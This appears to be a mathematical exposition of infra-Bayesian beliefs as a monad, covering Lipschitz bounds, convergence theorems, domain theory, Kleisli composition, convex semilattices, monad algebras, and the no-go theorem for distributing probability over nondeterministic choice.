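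The associative law concerns a belief h over X, a kernel K from X to Y and a kernel L from Y to Z. We can push h through K and then push the result through L, which gives

bind(bind(h, K), L)(f) = bind(h, K)(y ↦ L(y)(f)) = h(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ L(y)(f))).

Or we can first combine K and L into one kernel, x ↦ bind(K(x), L), and push h through that:

bind(h, x ↦ bind(K(x), L))(f) = h(x ↦ bind(K(x), L)(f)) = h(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ L(y)(f))).

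The two results are the same.

### The continuation monad

These calculations only substitute definitions and don't use concavity, monotonicity or continuity, so they also work for arbitrary functionals. The continuation monad has the same unit and bind, but sends X to the set of all maps (X → R) → R, from real-valued functions on X to real numbers. Its name comes from programming, where f represents the rest of the computation, which runs once x is known.

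*Uncertainty in all its flavours* explains that the continuation monad contains both probabilistic and set-valued beliefs. A distribution becomes the functional that maps a payoff to its expected value, and a set of possible outcomes becomes the one that maps a payoff to its minimum over the set. But the monad also contains functionals that make little sense as beliefs, such as the one that gives every payoff the value 7.

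For a smaller monad, we need a class of functionals that contains every unit(x) and is closed under bind. We must also check that the payoff x ↦ K(x)(f) is in the domain of h. So the difficult part is showing that bind preserves the conditions defining the class, as it does when K is an infrakernel.

Bind preserves some of these conditions only when others hold. For example, it doesn't preserve concavity without monotonicity. The functional h(f) = −f(x) is linear and therefore concave, but not monotone. If K(x)(f) is the smaller of f(a) and f(b), then bind(h, K)(f) is the larger of −f(a) and −f(b), which isn't concave.

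### Expectation transformers for programs

An infrakernel K from X to Y turns each payoff f on Y into a payoff on X, x ↦ K(x)(f). Carroll Morgan, Annabelle McIver and their colleagues developed this backward view in the 1990s for programs that make some choices at random and leave others to a demon, who plays the same role as Murphy. A program's expectation transformer takes a nonnegative payoff on final states and returns its worst-case expected value for each initial state. If program A runs before program B, we apply B's transformer first and then A's, just as bind evaluates the last kernel first.

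The value of a random choice is the average of its branches' values, and the value of an open choice is their minimum. The value of a loop is the least solution of an equation. For example, suppose a program repeatedly attempts a task. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, ends the program in failure with probability 0.1, and otherwise leads to another attempt. If success has value 1 and failure has value 0, the program's value v satisfies v = 0.2 + 0.7v, so v = 2/3.

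If the demon can choose before each attempt whether to make it or wait, the equation becomes v = min(v, 0.2 + 0.7v), which every v from 0 to 2/3 satisfies. The least solution, 0, is correct because the program never succeeds if the demon waits forever.

On a finite state space, Morgan, McIver and their colleagues characterised these transformers by one inequality, sublinearity. For payoffs f and f′ and nonnegative numbers a, a′ and c, a transformer t satisfies

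t(af + a′f′ ⊖ c) ≥ a·t(f) + a′·t(f′) ⊖ c,

where ⊖ means subtraction that stops at 0. Transformers with this property are exactly those that come from suitable closed convex sets of measures with total weight at most 1. The missing weight is the probability that the program never stops, which earns nothing.

In a-measure terms, every element of these sets has λ ≤ 1 and b = 0. Doubling a payoff therefore doubles its value, which isn't true of infrakernels with offsets. But the transformers allow a guaranteed payoff of 1 to be worth less than 1, which normalisation rules out for infradistributions.

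### Why the monad needs a Lipschitz bound

Infradistributions with arbitrary Lipschitz constants don't form a monad, because flattening can give infinite values. The mixture that diverged earlier, with probability 2⁻ⁿ on a belief with Lipschitz constant 4ⁿ, has a version in which X is a single point and a payoff is just a number c. For n = 1, 2, 3, … let

hₙ(c) = min(c, 4ⁿ·c).

The infradistribution hₙ comes from the a-measures with b = 0 and λ from 1 to 4ⁿ. It gives a guaranteed loss of 1 the value −4ⁿ. Flattening the distribution over □X that gives each hₙ probability 2⁻ⁿ would therefore give that loss the value −∞.

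The outputs of each infrakernel share a Lipschitz bound, which avoids this problem, so infrakernels compose and form a category. But flattening uses the identity map on □X as its kernel, and the outputs of that map have no common Lipschitz bound when □X contains every hₙ.

Allowing Lipschitz constants up to some fixed L above 1 doesn't help, because flattening can square the constant. For example, min(c, 2c) has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and doubles losses. If we have the same kind of belief about whether min(c, 2c) is right, a loss of 1 is doubled twice, to −4. A bound below 1 would exclude certainty, so only a bound of 1 works.

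Appel therefore built the monad from 1-Lipschitz functionals and also dropped normalisation. An inframeasure h must satisfy h(0) ≥ 0, but not h(0) = 0 or h(1) = 1. Without normalisation, an agent doesn't have to rescale its belief after an update, a step that had pushed some weights above 1.

If we keep normalisation, the monad already works on Polish spaces. Every k in □X then has k(0) = 0 and is 1-Lipschitz, so k(f) can't exceed the largest absolute value of f. Appel's later convergence results imply that k ↦ k(f) is also continuous and that □X is Polish.

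Without normalisation, k(0) can be arbitrarily large, so k ↦ k(f) has a lower bound but no upper bound. Flattening then requires values for unbounded payoffs.

### Monotone and dominated convergence

An inframeasure extends to lower semicontinuous payoffs that are bounded below, including those that take the value ∞, through its values on the continuous payoffs below them. Appel justified this extension with a monotone convergence theorem. If such payoffs fₙ on a Polish space increase pointwise to f, then h(fₙ) converges to h(f) for every inframeasure h.

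Total ignorance on a compact space illustrates why this works. If the minimum of every fₙ is at most c, then the points where fₙ is at most c form a nonempty closed set, and these sets shrink as n grows. By compactness, some point lies in all of them. At that point f is at most c, so the minimum of f is also at most c.

Every lower semicontinuous payoff that is bounded below is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded continuous payoffs, so the theorem determines its value. Taking increasing limits again adds no new payoffs, because Diffractor proved that the results are still lower semicontinuous. In ordinary probability, by contrast, repeated limits reach every bounded measurable function.

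That wider extension relies on Lebesgue's dominated convergence theorem, which doesn't require sequences to be monotone as long as one integrable function bounds them all. The theorem fails for infradistributions. Let h be total ignorance about a number between 0 and 1. Let fₙ equal 1 everywhere except for a V-shaped dip between 0 and 2/2ⁿ, which reaches 0 at 1/2ⁿ. At any fixed point, fₙ equals 1 once n is large enough, so the sequence converges pointwise to the constant 1. But every fₙ has a minimum of 0, so h(fₙ) = 0 for every n, while h(1) = 1. A single probability distribution would eventually assign almost no probability to the dip, but under total ignorance Murphy can choose the point 1/2ⁿ for each n.

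### Beliefs about the results of programs

Lower semicontinuous payoffs are also the ones that domain theory requires. A domain is a partially ordered set whose points represent partial or complete results of a computation. For a program that prints an infinite sequence of bits, the points are the finite and infinite sequences, and a longer sequence ranks above each of its initial segments. The bottom point, ⊥, represents a program that never prints anything.

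A payoff on a domain has to respect this order. A more complete result never has a lower payoff, so ⊥ has the lowest, and the payoff of an infinite sequence is the limit of the payoffs of its initial segments. Total ignorance about a natural number isn't an infradistribution. But if a program either prints a natural number or runs forever without printing one, the worst case for every payoff f is f(⊥), so total ignorance about its output is the same belief as certainty that it prints nothing.

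Appel worked with ω-BC domains, which have these properties:

- Every increasing chain of results, and more generally every directed set (one in which any two members lie below a third), has a least upper bound.
- There is a bottom point.
- One can build every point as a limit of approximations from a fixed countable list. For bit sequences, the finite sequences suffice.
- Any points with an upper bound have a least upper bound. For example, 10 and 101 have the least upper bound 101, while 10 and 11 contradict each other and have no upper bound.

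Ordered so that more informative ones rank higher, the inframeasures over an ω-BC domain or a compact Polish space also form an ω-BC domain. To prove this, Appel first showed that the functionals with the right kind of continuity form an ω-BC domain. The inframeasures are a subset of these functionals, closed under least upper bounds of directed sets and greatest lower bounds of nonempty sets. The map that sends each functional to the least inframeasure above it is therefore continuous and onto the subset, and such a map preserves the properties that define an ω-BC domain.

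This argument also needs a fixed Lipschitz bound. Without one, the greatest lower bound of the beliefs hₙ would assign −∞ to a loss of 1. The same proof covers homogeneous, C-additive and crisp infradistributions, provided they are 1-Lipschitz. Appel left the sharp case open, because the intersection of compact sets on a domain need not be compact.

Daniel Filan conjectured that the construction is a monad, and Appel confirmed it. The unit and bind are the ones given above. The kernels need only be lower semicontinuous, so they can model the ball at the top of the ridge with total ignorance about which way it rolls.

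### Recursive types

In programming languages such as Haskell, you can define a type in terms of itself. For example, the type of infinite bit sequences satisfies D ≅ D + D, where ≅ means "has the same structure as" and + puts a new bottom point below two separate copies, one for each possible first bit. Domain theory solves such an equation by starting with a single point, repeatedly substituting the result into the right side, and taking a limit of the stages.

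Appel showed that □ can appear in these equations alongside pairs, functions and the other usual constructions. For example, suppose two players are uncertain about a situation S and about each other's beliefs. The equation

T ≅ □(S × T)

defines a type T of belief that covers both. The stages begin with no information, then give beliefs about S, then beliefs about S and the other player's beliefs about S, and so on.

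Ordinary probability distributions over a domain are harder to use this way. They also form a domain, but generally not a bounded-complete one, because two distributions with a common upper bound may have no least upper bound. In the 1990s, Achim Jung and Regina Tix studied which classes of domains avoid this difficulty. Infradistributions avoid it because Murphy's choices supply the missing greatest lower bounds.

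A Haskell program could represent an inframeasure by the type (a → Double) → Double, which is the type of the continuation monad with floating-point numbers in place of real numbers. But Haskell's type checker would accept any functional of this type, so the programmer would have to make sure that it was monotone, concave and 1-Lipschitz.

### The Kleisli category

Every monad has a Kleisli category, in which an arrow from X to Y is a kernel from X to beliefs over Y. For the Giry monad, the arrows are Markov kernels. For infradistributions they are infrakernels, and the composite of K from X to Y with L from Y to Z is

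(L∘K)(x)(f) = K(x)(y ↦ L(y)(f)).

The unit is the identity arrow, and the monad laws make this a category. The unit laws mean that composing with the identity changes nothing, and the associative law means that the grouping of successive compositions doesn't affect the result.

For Markov kernels between finite spaces, composition is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, which nLab writes as

p(z|x) = Σ p(z|y)·p(y|x), summed over y.

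The infradistribution formula reduces to this when K(x) and L(y) are single distributions and f equals 1 at z and 0 elsewhere. In general, though, composing infrakernels requires knowing more than the lowest probability of every event.

Suppose a player may win, draw or lose a match. Nobody knows how likely a draw is, but the player is as likely to win as to lose. A winner gets a prize, a loser doesn't, and after a draw a fair coin decides. The player's chance of the prize is then 1/2 however likely a draw is. A second belief allows every distribution in which a win and a loss each have a probability of at most 1/2. It gives every event the same lowest probability as the first belief does. For example, under both beliefs the lowest probability is 0 for a win, a draw or a loss alone, and 1/2 for "win or draw". But the second belief allows a loss and a draw to have probability 1/2 each, so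 the player's worst-case chance of the prize is 1/4. Composing the kernels means applying K(x) to a payoff of 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, which isn't a bet on any event.

Associativity can save work in long chains. Take the machine that stays good with probability 0.7 to 0.9 and, if bad, becomes good with probability 0.2 to 0.4. Composing its kernel with itself gives the transition over two days, composing that with itself gives four days, and a third composition gives eight:

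| Days | Chance of good, starting good | Chance of good, starting bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.438 to 0.813 | 0.375 to 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.402 to 0.801 | 0.398 to 0.797 |

Ten compositions would cover 1,024 days. With more than two states, the credal sets may gain corners at each composition, so the saving can be smaller.

The Kleisli category also contains the simpler kinds of transition. Ordinary functions, Markov kernels and compact-set-valued maps each compose among themselves in the usual way. For example, if K and L are set-valued maps, the possible results of L∘K from x are the points that lie in L(y) for some y in K(x).

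A belief over X is an arrow from the one-point space to X, because a kernel from a single point picks out one belief. Pushing a belief h through K is then the composite K∘h, so the same composition rule applies to beliefs and transitions.

Arrows into the one-point space represent discarding a result. In ordinary probability, there is only one such arrow from each space, because there is only one distribution on a single point. Lynch (2023), in *Is the Kleisli category of the infradistributions monad a copy-discard category?*, calls the category of infrakernels InfraStoch and points out that this uniqueness fails if the empty set counts as a belief, since there are then two beliefs over a single point, certainty and contradiction.

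Offsets have a similar effect even without contradictions. On a single point, min(c, 1) is a normalised, 1-Lipschitz belief that differs from certainty, because it assigns the value 1 to a guaranteed payoff of 2. If we apply a kernel K and then discard its output, a guaranteed payoff c has the value K(x)(c). This is the same as discarding the input x without applying K exactly when K(x)(c) = c for all x and c. That condition is the C-additivity needed to recover h from h⋉K.

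## Convex sets of distributions and the algebras behind them

Computer scientists reached nearly the same monad while studying programs that make some choices at random and leave others open. Their convex-set monad sends a set X to the set of nonempty, finitely generated convex sets of finite distributions over X. A finite distribution gives positive probability to only finitely many points. A convex set is finitely generated if it consists of all weighted averages of some finite list of its members. Over a finite space, these sets are the crisp infradistributions with finitely many corners.

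### Flattening a set of sets

The unit sends a point x to the set whose only member is certainty about x. Flattening, which category theorists call multiplication, takes more work. Mio and Vignudelli (2020), in *Monads and Quantitative Equational Theories for Nondeterminism and Probability*, define it in two steps, starting from a convex set of distributions over convex sets. Take one of these distributions, and suppose it gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the sets S₁, …, Sₙ. Its weighted Minkowski sum consists of all the distributions

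p₁·d₁ + … + pₙ·dₙ, with each dᵢ taken from Sᵢ.

The flattened set is the union of these sums over every distribution in the starting set.

For example, take the dealer with two coins. The first coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the second's is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the dealer picks the first with a probability q between 0.5 and 0.7. Each q gives one weighted Minkowski sum:

| q | Heads from the first coin | Heads from the second coin | Sum |
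|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.31 to 0.51 |

The union runs from 0.25 to 0.51, the same range we got for the infraprior from bets. The two methods always agree because, as with any mixture, the lowest expected payoff over a weighted Minkowski sum is the weighted average of the lowest expected payoffs over the Sᵢ. The lowest expected payoff over the union is then the minimum of this average over the starting set, which is flatten(B)(f) = B(k ↦ k(f)).

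The union must be taken over the whole starting set, not just its corners. If we know nothing about how the dealer picks, the corners q = 0 and q = 1 leave a gap between 0.3 and 0.4, which intermediate values of q fill. The full union is always convex, because an average of a distribution from the sum for q and one from the sum for q′ belongs to the sum for an average of q and q′.

### Previsions

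In *The Theory of Traces for Systems with Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (2018), Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli trace the monad to two lines of work. One is domain theory, where Michael Mislove, Jean Goubault-Larrecq, and Regina Tix with Klaus Keimel and Gordon Plotkin developed versions of it between 2000 and 2009. The other is the work of Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel, who started from equations that nondeterministic and probabilistic choice should satisfy. In 2008, Bart Jacobs studied a generalisation of the monad in detail.

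Goubault-Larrecq's version is the closest to infradistributions because it uses functionals. He introduced it for domains in 2007. Goubault-Larrecq (2024), in *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice*, extends it to all topological spaces. A prevision F assigns a value to every lower semicontinuous payoff f with values from 0 to ∞. It satisfies F(af) = a·F(f) for every a ≥ 0, and it preserves the limits of increasing families of payoffs. It is superlinear if

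F(f + f′) ≥ F(f) + F(f′),

and normalised if F(1 + f) = 1 + F(f). These are essentially the conditions that make a lower prevision coherent in Walley's theory and an infradistribution crisp. The unit and flattening are also the same as for infradistributions, and Goubault-Larrecq points out that one checks the monad laws exactly as for the continuation monad.

He also proved a counterpart of LF-duality. Normalised superlinear previsions correspond to nonempty, compact, convex, saturated sets of probability valuations, which resemble distributions but assign weights only to open sets. A set is saturated if, for each valuation it contains, it also contains every valuation that gives each open set at least as much weight. The prevision's value at f is the lowest expected value of f over the corresponding set.

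On a compact metrizable space, every set of probability distributions is saturated. If one distribution gave every open set at least as much weight as another did, and gave some open set more, it would give that set's complement less. The complement is the intersection of a shrinking sequence of open sets, so the first distribution would also give one of those open sets less weight, which is a contradiction. The normalised superlinear previsions on such a space are therefore exactly the crisp infradistributions. To value a payoff that is sometimes negative, one adds a constant to make it nonnegative, then subtracts the constant from the resulting value.

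Superlinear previsions form a monad even without normalisation or a Lipschitz bound, whereas infradistributions need the bound to keep flattening from producing −∞. Previsions are defined on non-negative payoffs and can take the value ∞. For example, suppose that for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, the prevision that multiplies every payoff by 4ⁿ has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Flattening then gives a constant payoff of 1 the value 2 + 4 + 8 + … = ∞, and the result is still a prevision.

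### Why the sets are convex

We can also describe the monad by equations. Write x ⊕ y for an open choice between x and y, and x +ₚ y for x with probability p and y with probability 1 − p. A convex semilattice is a set with these operations, for every p strictly between 0 and 1, that satisfies three groups of laws:

- **Choice.** The order and grouping of options don't matter, and x ⊕ x = x.
- **Averages.** x +ₚ x = x, and one can reorder or regroup an average if one adjusts the weights to match.
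- **Distributivity.** (x ⊕ y) +ₚ z = (x +ₚ z) ⊕ (y +ₚ z).

For convex sets of distributions S and T, S ⊕ T is the convex hull of S ∪ T and represents the worst-case union of two beliefs. S +ₚ T is the weighted Minkowski sum of S and T and represents a mixture of the two beliefs.

To see why distributivity is reasonable, suppose a coin lands heads with probability p. After heads, someone chooses between x and y, and after tails, the result is z. Making the choice before the toss leads to the same possibilities, since the choice only matters after heads.

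Convexity follows from these laws. An average of x ⊕ y with itself is x ⊕ y, and distributing over both copies gives

x ⊕ y = (x ⊕ y) +ₚ (x ⊕ y)

= (x +ₚ x) ⊕ (x +ₚ y) ⊕ (y +ₚ x) ⊕ (y +ₚ y)

= x ⊕ y ⊕ (x +ₚ y) ⊕ (y +ₚ x).

The last line already has x +ₚ y among its options, so offering that option again changes nothing:

x ⊕ y = x ⊕ y ⊕ (x +ₚ y).

An open choice between x and y therefore includes every average of them. In the first line, the same open choice follows whether the coin lands heads or tails, so whoever makes the choice can pick x after heads and y after tails. Mio and Vignudelli credit Roberto Segala with the same observation about schedulers, the parts of a system that decide which process runs next. A scheduler that can run either of two processes can also toss a biased coin to decide between them.

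The opposite law, x ⊕ (y +ₚ z) = (x ⊕ y) +ₚ (x ⊕ z), doesn't hold in general. Let x, y and z be payoffs of 1/2, 0 and 1, let p be 1/2, and let Murphy make the choice, so ⊕ is the minimum. On the left, he chooses before the coin toss between a guaranteed 1/2 and a toss that averages 1/2, so the value is 1/2. On the right, he chooses after seeing the toss, so the payoff is 0 half the time and 1/2 otherwise, and the value is 1/4. Some researchers have studied theories with this law instead.

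Bonchi and colleagues proved that convex semilattices present the monad, so two expressions built from points, choices and averages describe the same convex set exactly when they can be proved equal from the laws. The result was partly known, but they could find no published proof.

Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli (2020) gave a second proof in *Presenting convex sets of probability distributions by convex semilattices and unique bases*. It uses the fact that every finitely generated convex set has a unique smallest list of generators, namely its corners. A corner isn't a weighted average of other members, so every list of generators must include it, and the corners together generate the set. One can therefore compare two expressions by comparing the corners of the sets they describe. For example, suppose an expression has three options, which give y probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 3/4, and x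 the rest. The middle option is a weighted average of the other two, so removing it leaves an equal expression.

### Two extra points for stored reward

Convex semilattices cover crisp beliefs, but an a-measure also has an offset b. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and λ + b is at most 1, we can turn the a-measure (λμ, b) into a probability distribution by adding two points to X. The first, "full utility", has payoff 1 and probability b. The second, "none", has payoff 0 and probability 1 − λ − b. The expected payoff for a payoff function f is then λμ(f) + b, the value that the a-measure assigns to f.

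The game with COPY and REVERSE HEADS shows what the extra points mean. After the coin shows heads, and before normalisation, the agent's belief comes from two a-measures:

| Environment | Weight on the environment | Full utility | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Tails had probability 0.5. In COPY, the agent would have earned 1 on tails, so all of that probability goes to full utility. In REVERSE HEADS, it would have earned 0.5 on tails, which is worth the same as an even chance of full utility or none.

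This reading no longer works after normalisation, which gives COPY a weight of 1 and an offset of 0.5. These add up to 1.5, which is too large for a probability distribution. The monad that uses the two extra points therefore consists of inframeasures, which needn't be normalised. The normalised ones are cohomogeneous. They have λ + b exactly equal to 1 at every minimal a-measure, so "none" has probability 0.

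The title of the online discussion *Kosoy’s infrabayesian monad □ is given by P+∘Δ∘(−+2)* sums up the construction. Reading from right to left, one adds two points, takes distributions and then takes sets of them. But many different sets give every payoff the same worst case. Murphy would never choose full utility if he had another option, and he could never do better than none. This amounts to two more laws:

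x ⊕ full = x and x ⊕ none = none.

On finite spaces, these laws identify finitely generated sets exactly when they have the same worst cases. Suppose we move 0.1 of the weight on REVERSE HEADS to full utility and offer Murphy the result as a third option. It never yields less utility than the original option, so the laws let us remove it. The standard set form of an infradistribution also handles this redundancy.

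Nardo's *Uncertainty in all its flavours* characterises infra-Bayesian uncertainty as the minimal way to cover possibility, probability and reward. The open choices supply possibility, the averages supply probability, and the two extra points supply reward. Over an empty space, only the extra points remain, and a belief is a number from 0 to 1, the lowest probability of full utility.

### Programs that may never finish

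Program semantics often adds one extra point, ★, to represent a run that never finishes. Distributions over X together with ★ are the same as subdistributions over X, whose total weight may be less than 1. This construction gives several monads, depending on which laws ★ satisfies.

Suppose a program has only one possible result, and someone chooses between a way of running it that finishes with probability 0.9 and one that finishes with probability 0.5.

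| Laws for ★ | What the monad records | This program |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest and highest probability of finishing | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| x ⊕ ★ = ★ | Lowest probability of finishing | 0.5 |
| x ⊕ ★ = x | Highest probability of finishing | 0.9 |
| x ⊕ ★ = x and x +ₚ ★ = ★ | Whether some option is certain to finish | ★ |

Bonchi and colleagues use the first three to test processes. In their example, action a leads either to state x₁ or to a fair coin toss between x₂ and x₃. Action b is possible from x₁ and x₂ but not from x₃. The probability of a followed by b is 1 under the first option and 1/2 under the second, so the lowest is 1/2 and the highest is 1.

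*Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, 2020) compares the last two rows. The law x +ₚ ★ = ★ is called the black-hole law because any chance of ★ turns the whole average into ★. The resulting monad adds the empty set to the convex sets of full distributions, which suits a common model of systems that either stop or move to a new state. But the monad can't distinguish a program that finishes with probability 0.99 from one that never finishes.

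The black-hole law also conflicts with measuring distances between programs. If averages depend continuously on their weights, x mixed with a tiny chance of ★ is close to x. But the law makes this mixture equal to ★, so x is arbitrarily close to ★, which means the distance between them is 0. Mio and colleagues proved that the corresponding theory of distances is trivial. They found a well-behaved monad for distances by dropping the black-hole law and keeping x ⊕ ★ = x.

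Another possible law, x +ₚ ★ = x, would erase probabilities. Starting from x +ₚ y, one could replace x with an average of x and ★, regroup to pair ★ with y, and then drop ★. This would reduce the weight of x without changing the value of the expression.

The second row matches the expectation transformers of Morgan, McIver and their colleagues, in which a program that never stops has value zero and a demon makes the choices. The third row matches beliefs that are closed convex sets of subdistributions and include, with each member, every smaller subdistribution. One commenter in *Kosoy’s infrabayesian monad □ is given by P+∘Δ∘(−+2)* prefers these to the version with two extra points. The commenter reads the missing weight as a contradiction between assumptions and observations, as in the model of Newcomb's problem, where a contradiction counts as the best outcome for the agent. The other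 commenter replied that one can equally read the missing weight as a game that ends in the agent's favour, since the algebra is the same.

### Finitely many corners and bare sets

Infradistributions are more general than the convex-set monad in two ways. First, their sets must be closed but needn't be finitely generated. For example, over three outcomes, the distributions within a small fixed relative entropy of a reference model form a region with a curved boundary. This region is a crisp infradistribution, but it has infinitely many extreme points, so it isn't finitely generated. Flattening finitely generated sets always gives a finitely generated set, but taking limits may not, as when polygons with more and more sides approach a disc.

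Second, infradistributions take the topology of X into account. The convex-set monad treats X as a bare set, with no notion of closeness, which severely restricts it when X is infinite. It excludes the uniform distribution on [0, 1], because that distribution doesn't have finite support. It also excludes total ignorance about a number in [0, 1], because the set of all distributions on [0, 1] has infinitely many extreme points.

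In return, kernels don't have to be continuous. For example, the dial whose chance of a win jumps at setting 0 is a valid kernel for the convex-set monad. This dial left Murphy with no worst choice earlier, but a finitely generated belief about the setting involves only finitely many settings, so one of them is always the worst.

Mio and Vignudelli adapted the convex-set monad to metric spaces. They used the Hausdorff distance between sets of distributions, as Kosoy and Appel did for stationary beliefs. Flattening two beliefs about beliefs never increases the distance between them, although proving this took detailed calculations.

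### Spaces with a worst-case average

An algebra of a monad is a space A with a map that collapses each belief about points of A to a point of A. The map must send certainty about a point to that point. For a belief about beliefs, it must give the same result whether we first flatten it into one belief or first collapse each inner belief to a point. For ordinary probability, such a map is an average, like the centre of mass of a distribution over a triangle.

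Appel worked out the algebras of the inframeasure monad with two extra points. He proved that a compact metrizable space A is an algebra exactly when it has four features:

1. **Averages.** A continuous map sends each probability distribution over A to a point of A and makes A an algebra of the probability monad.
2. **Infima.** A continuous map sends each nonempty compact subset of A to a point of A and makes A an algebra of the monad of such subsets. The point is the subset's infimum in the ordering where a ≤ c means that {a, c} is sent to a.
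3. **A top point.** Some point is at least as high as every other in this ordering.
4. **Compatibility.** Given a probability distribution over compact subsets, averaging their infima gives the same point as choosing one point from each subset, averaging the chosen points, and taking the infimum over all the ways to choose.

The fourth condition extends the distributive law to infinitely many sets. A always has a bottom point, because it is compact and so has an infimum.

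To collapse a belief, we send full utility to the top point and zero utility to the bottom point, average each distribution in the belief's set, and take the infimum of the averages, so certainty of full utility collapses to the top point. Conversely, every algebra must have averages, because a single probability distribution is a belief, and infima, because total ignorance over a compact set is also a belief.

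The numbers from 0 to 1 pass all four tests, with the expected value as the average, the minimum as the infimum and 1 as the top point. Compatibility holds because the lowest average comes from choosing the minimum of every set. For example, if the sets {0.2, 0.8} and {0.4, 0.6} each have probability 1/2, their minima average 0.3. Choosing one number from each set gives averages of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, whose minimum is also 0.3.

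This algebra produces the values we have been assigning to payoffs. If f takes values in [0, 1], pushing h forward along f gives f∗(h), a belief about a number. The algebra collapses this belief by evaluating it at the identity function, which gives h(f).

Closed intervals inside [0, 1] are nearly an algebra but fail the third test. We can average two intervals by averaging their lower ends and their upper ends, and define the infimum of a family as the smallest interval that contains every member. These two operations are compatible. An interval ranks above any other interval that contains it, so a top interval would have to lie inside every other one, and no interval lies inside both [0, 0] and [1, 1]. Intervals can therefore collapse crisp beliefs, but they have no top element to which full utility could be sent.

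A space with two points, 0 and 1, has infima and a top point but fails the first test. The distributions over it form a line segment that runs from certainty about 0 to certainty about 1. No continuous map from this segment to the space can send one end to 0 and the other to 1, because it would have to pass through points in between, and the space has none.

Without topology, this obstacle disappears. The set {0, 1} is a convex semilattice if x ⊕ y and x +ₚ y are both defined as the smaller of x and y. The average of 0 and 1 is then 0 even if 0 has a probability of one in a million, and it jumps to 1 only when that probability reaches zero.

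## Why probability and nondeterministic choice do not combine directly

The convex-set monad handles chance and open choice together, but it isn't the composite of the distribution monad D and the powerset monad P. D sends a set X to the finite distributions over X, and P sends X to its nonempty finite subsets. (P stood for probability distributions earlier, but from here on it stands for subsets.) P's unit sends x to {x}, and its flattening takes the union of a set of sets. Applying D and then P gives PDX, the finite sets of distributions over X. These sets needn't be convex, and PD isn't a monad.

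### What a distributive law would provide

An element of PDPDX is a set of distributions over sets of distributions. We would like to flatten its two layers of sets with P's flattening and its two layers of distributions with D's, but the layers alternate, so we must first swap the middle two. A distributive law from DP to PD does this. For every X, it supplies a function λ that turns each distribution over subsets of X into a set of distributions over X, subject to five conditions:

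- **Naturality.** Renaming or merging points of X before applying λ gives the same result as doing so afterwards.
- **Unit of D.** If a set S is certain, λ returns the certainties about the members of S.
- **Unit of P.** If every set in the distribution has a single member, λ returns a single distribution, which gives each member its set's probability.
- **Flattening of D.** Flattening a distribution over distributions over sets and then applying λ gives the same result as applying λ to each layer in turn and then flattening.
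- **Flattening of P.** The same holds for a distribution over sets of sets.

Jon Beck proved in 1969 that such a law makes PD a monad. Zwart and Marsden (2020), in *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws*, explain that a monad built this way is better than an arbitrary monad structure on PD because it contains both D and P with their own units and flattenings. Programs that use only chance, or only open choice, therefore compose as they did before.

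The obvious candidate for λ is to pick one member from each set, in every possible way. Suppose a fair coin decides between {a, b} and {c, d}. We pick a or b after heads, and c or d after tails. The four possible plans give even mixtures of a and c, a and d, b and c, and b and d. If we then merge c with a and d with b, these become certainty about a, certainty about b, and an even mixture of a and b. But if we merge the points first, heads and tails both give {a, b}, so {a, b} is certain and picking a member gives only the two certainties. The candidate isn't natural because the two orders give different results.

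Varacca and Winskel, in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism* (2006), show the same failure in a three-line program. It stores the result of a fair coin toss as 0 or 1, resets the stored value to 0, and then lets a chooser set it to 0 or 1. If we combine the last two commands before adding the first, the chooser can act differently after each coin result, so the final value can be 0, 1 or an even mixture. If we combine the first two commands before adding the last, the stored value is certainly 0 when the choice arises, so the final value can only be 0 or 1. Composition isn't associative, because the stored value no longer records how the coin landed after the reset.

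### The impossibility proof

No other λ works either. Varacca and Winskel published a proof, which they credit to Gordon Plotkin, for a variant of D in which the weights needn't add up to 1. Zwart and Marsden give the proof for D itself.

Suppose a distributive law λ exists. Apply it to the even mixture of {a, b} and {c, d}, and call the resulting set of distributions R. We can merge the four points in three ways, each chosen so that a unit law tells us what λ returns:

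| Merge | The mixture becomes | Law used | λ returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| c with a, d with b | {a, b} for certain | Unit of D | Certainty about a, certainty about b |
| d with a, c with b | {a, b} for certain | Unit of D | Certainty about a, certainty about b |
| b with a, d with c | An even mixture of {a} and {c} | Unit of P | The even mixture of a and c |

By naturality, merging the points in the members of R must give the last column. When c merges with a and d with b, every member of R becomes a certainty, so it puts all its weight on {a, c} or all of it on {b, d}. When d merges with a and c with b, the same reasoning puts all its weight on {a, d} or all of it on {b, c}. Every member of R must therefore be certain of a single point, because each of the first two sets shares only one point with each of the last two. For instance, {a, c} and {a, d} share only a. But when b merges with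 a and d with c, every member of R must become the even mixture of a and c, which is a contradiction because merging points can't turn a certainty into a mixture.

The proof relies on three facts about chance and choice: averaging {a, b} with itself gives {a, b}, the order of the options doesn't matter, and offering an option twice is the same as offering it once. It doesn't use the two flattening laws, so dropping them wouldn't help.

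Zwart and Marsden report that Fredrik Dahlqvist and Renato Neves also ruled out a monad structure on PD that does not come from a distributive law.

### A general theorem, and the opposite direction

Zwart and Marsden turned Plotkin's argument into a test for other pairs of monads. They used a result of Maciej Piróg and Sam Staton that restates distributive laws in terms of expressions. A law from DP to PD exists exactly when one can combine the equations for chance and choice so that every expression equals an essentially unique choice between averages.

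For monads S and T, their simplest theorem says that there is no distributive law from ST to TS if both have suitable operations on two inputs. T needs an operation t with t(x, y) = t(y, x) and t(x, x) = x, and S needs an operation s with s(x, x) = x. There are also three conditions on variables:

- An expression in T that equals t(x, y) contains no variables except x and y.
- An expression in S that equals x contains no variable except x.
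- An expression in S that equals s(x, y) contains at least two variables.

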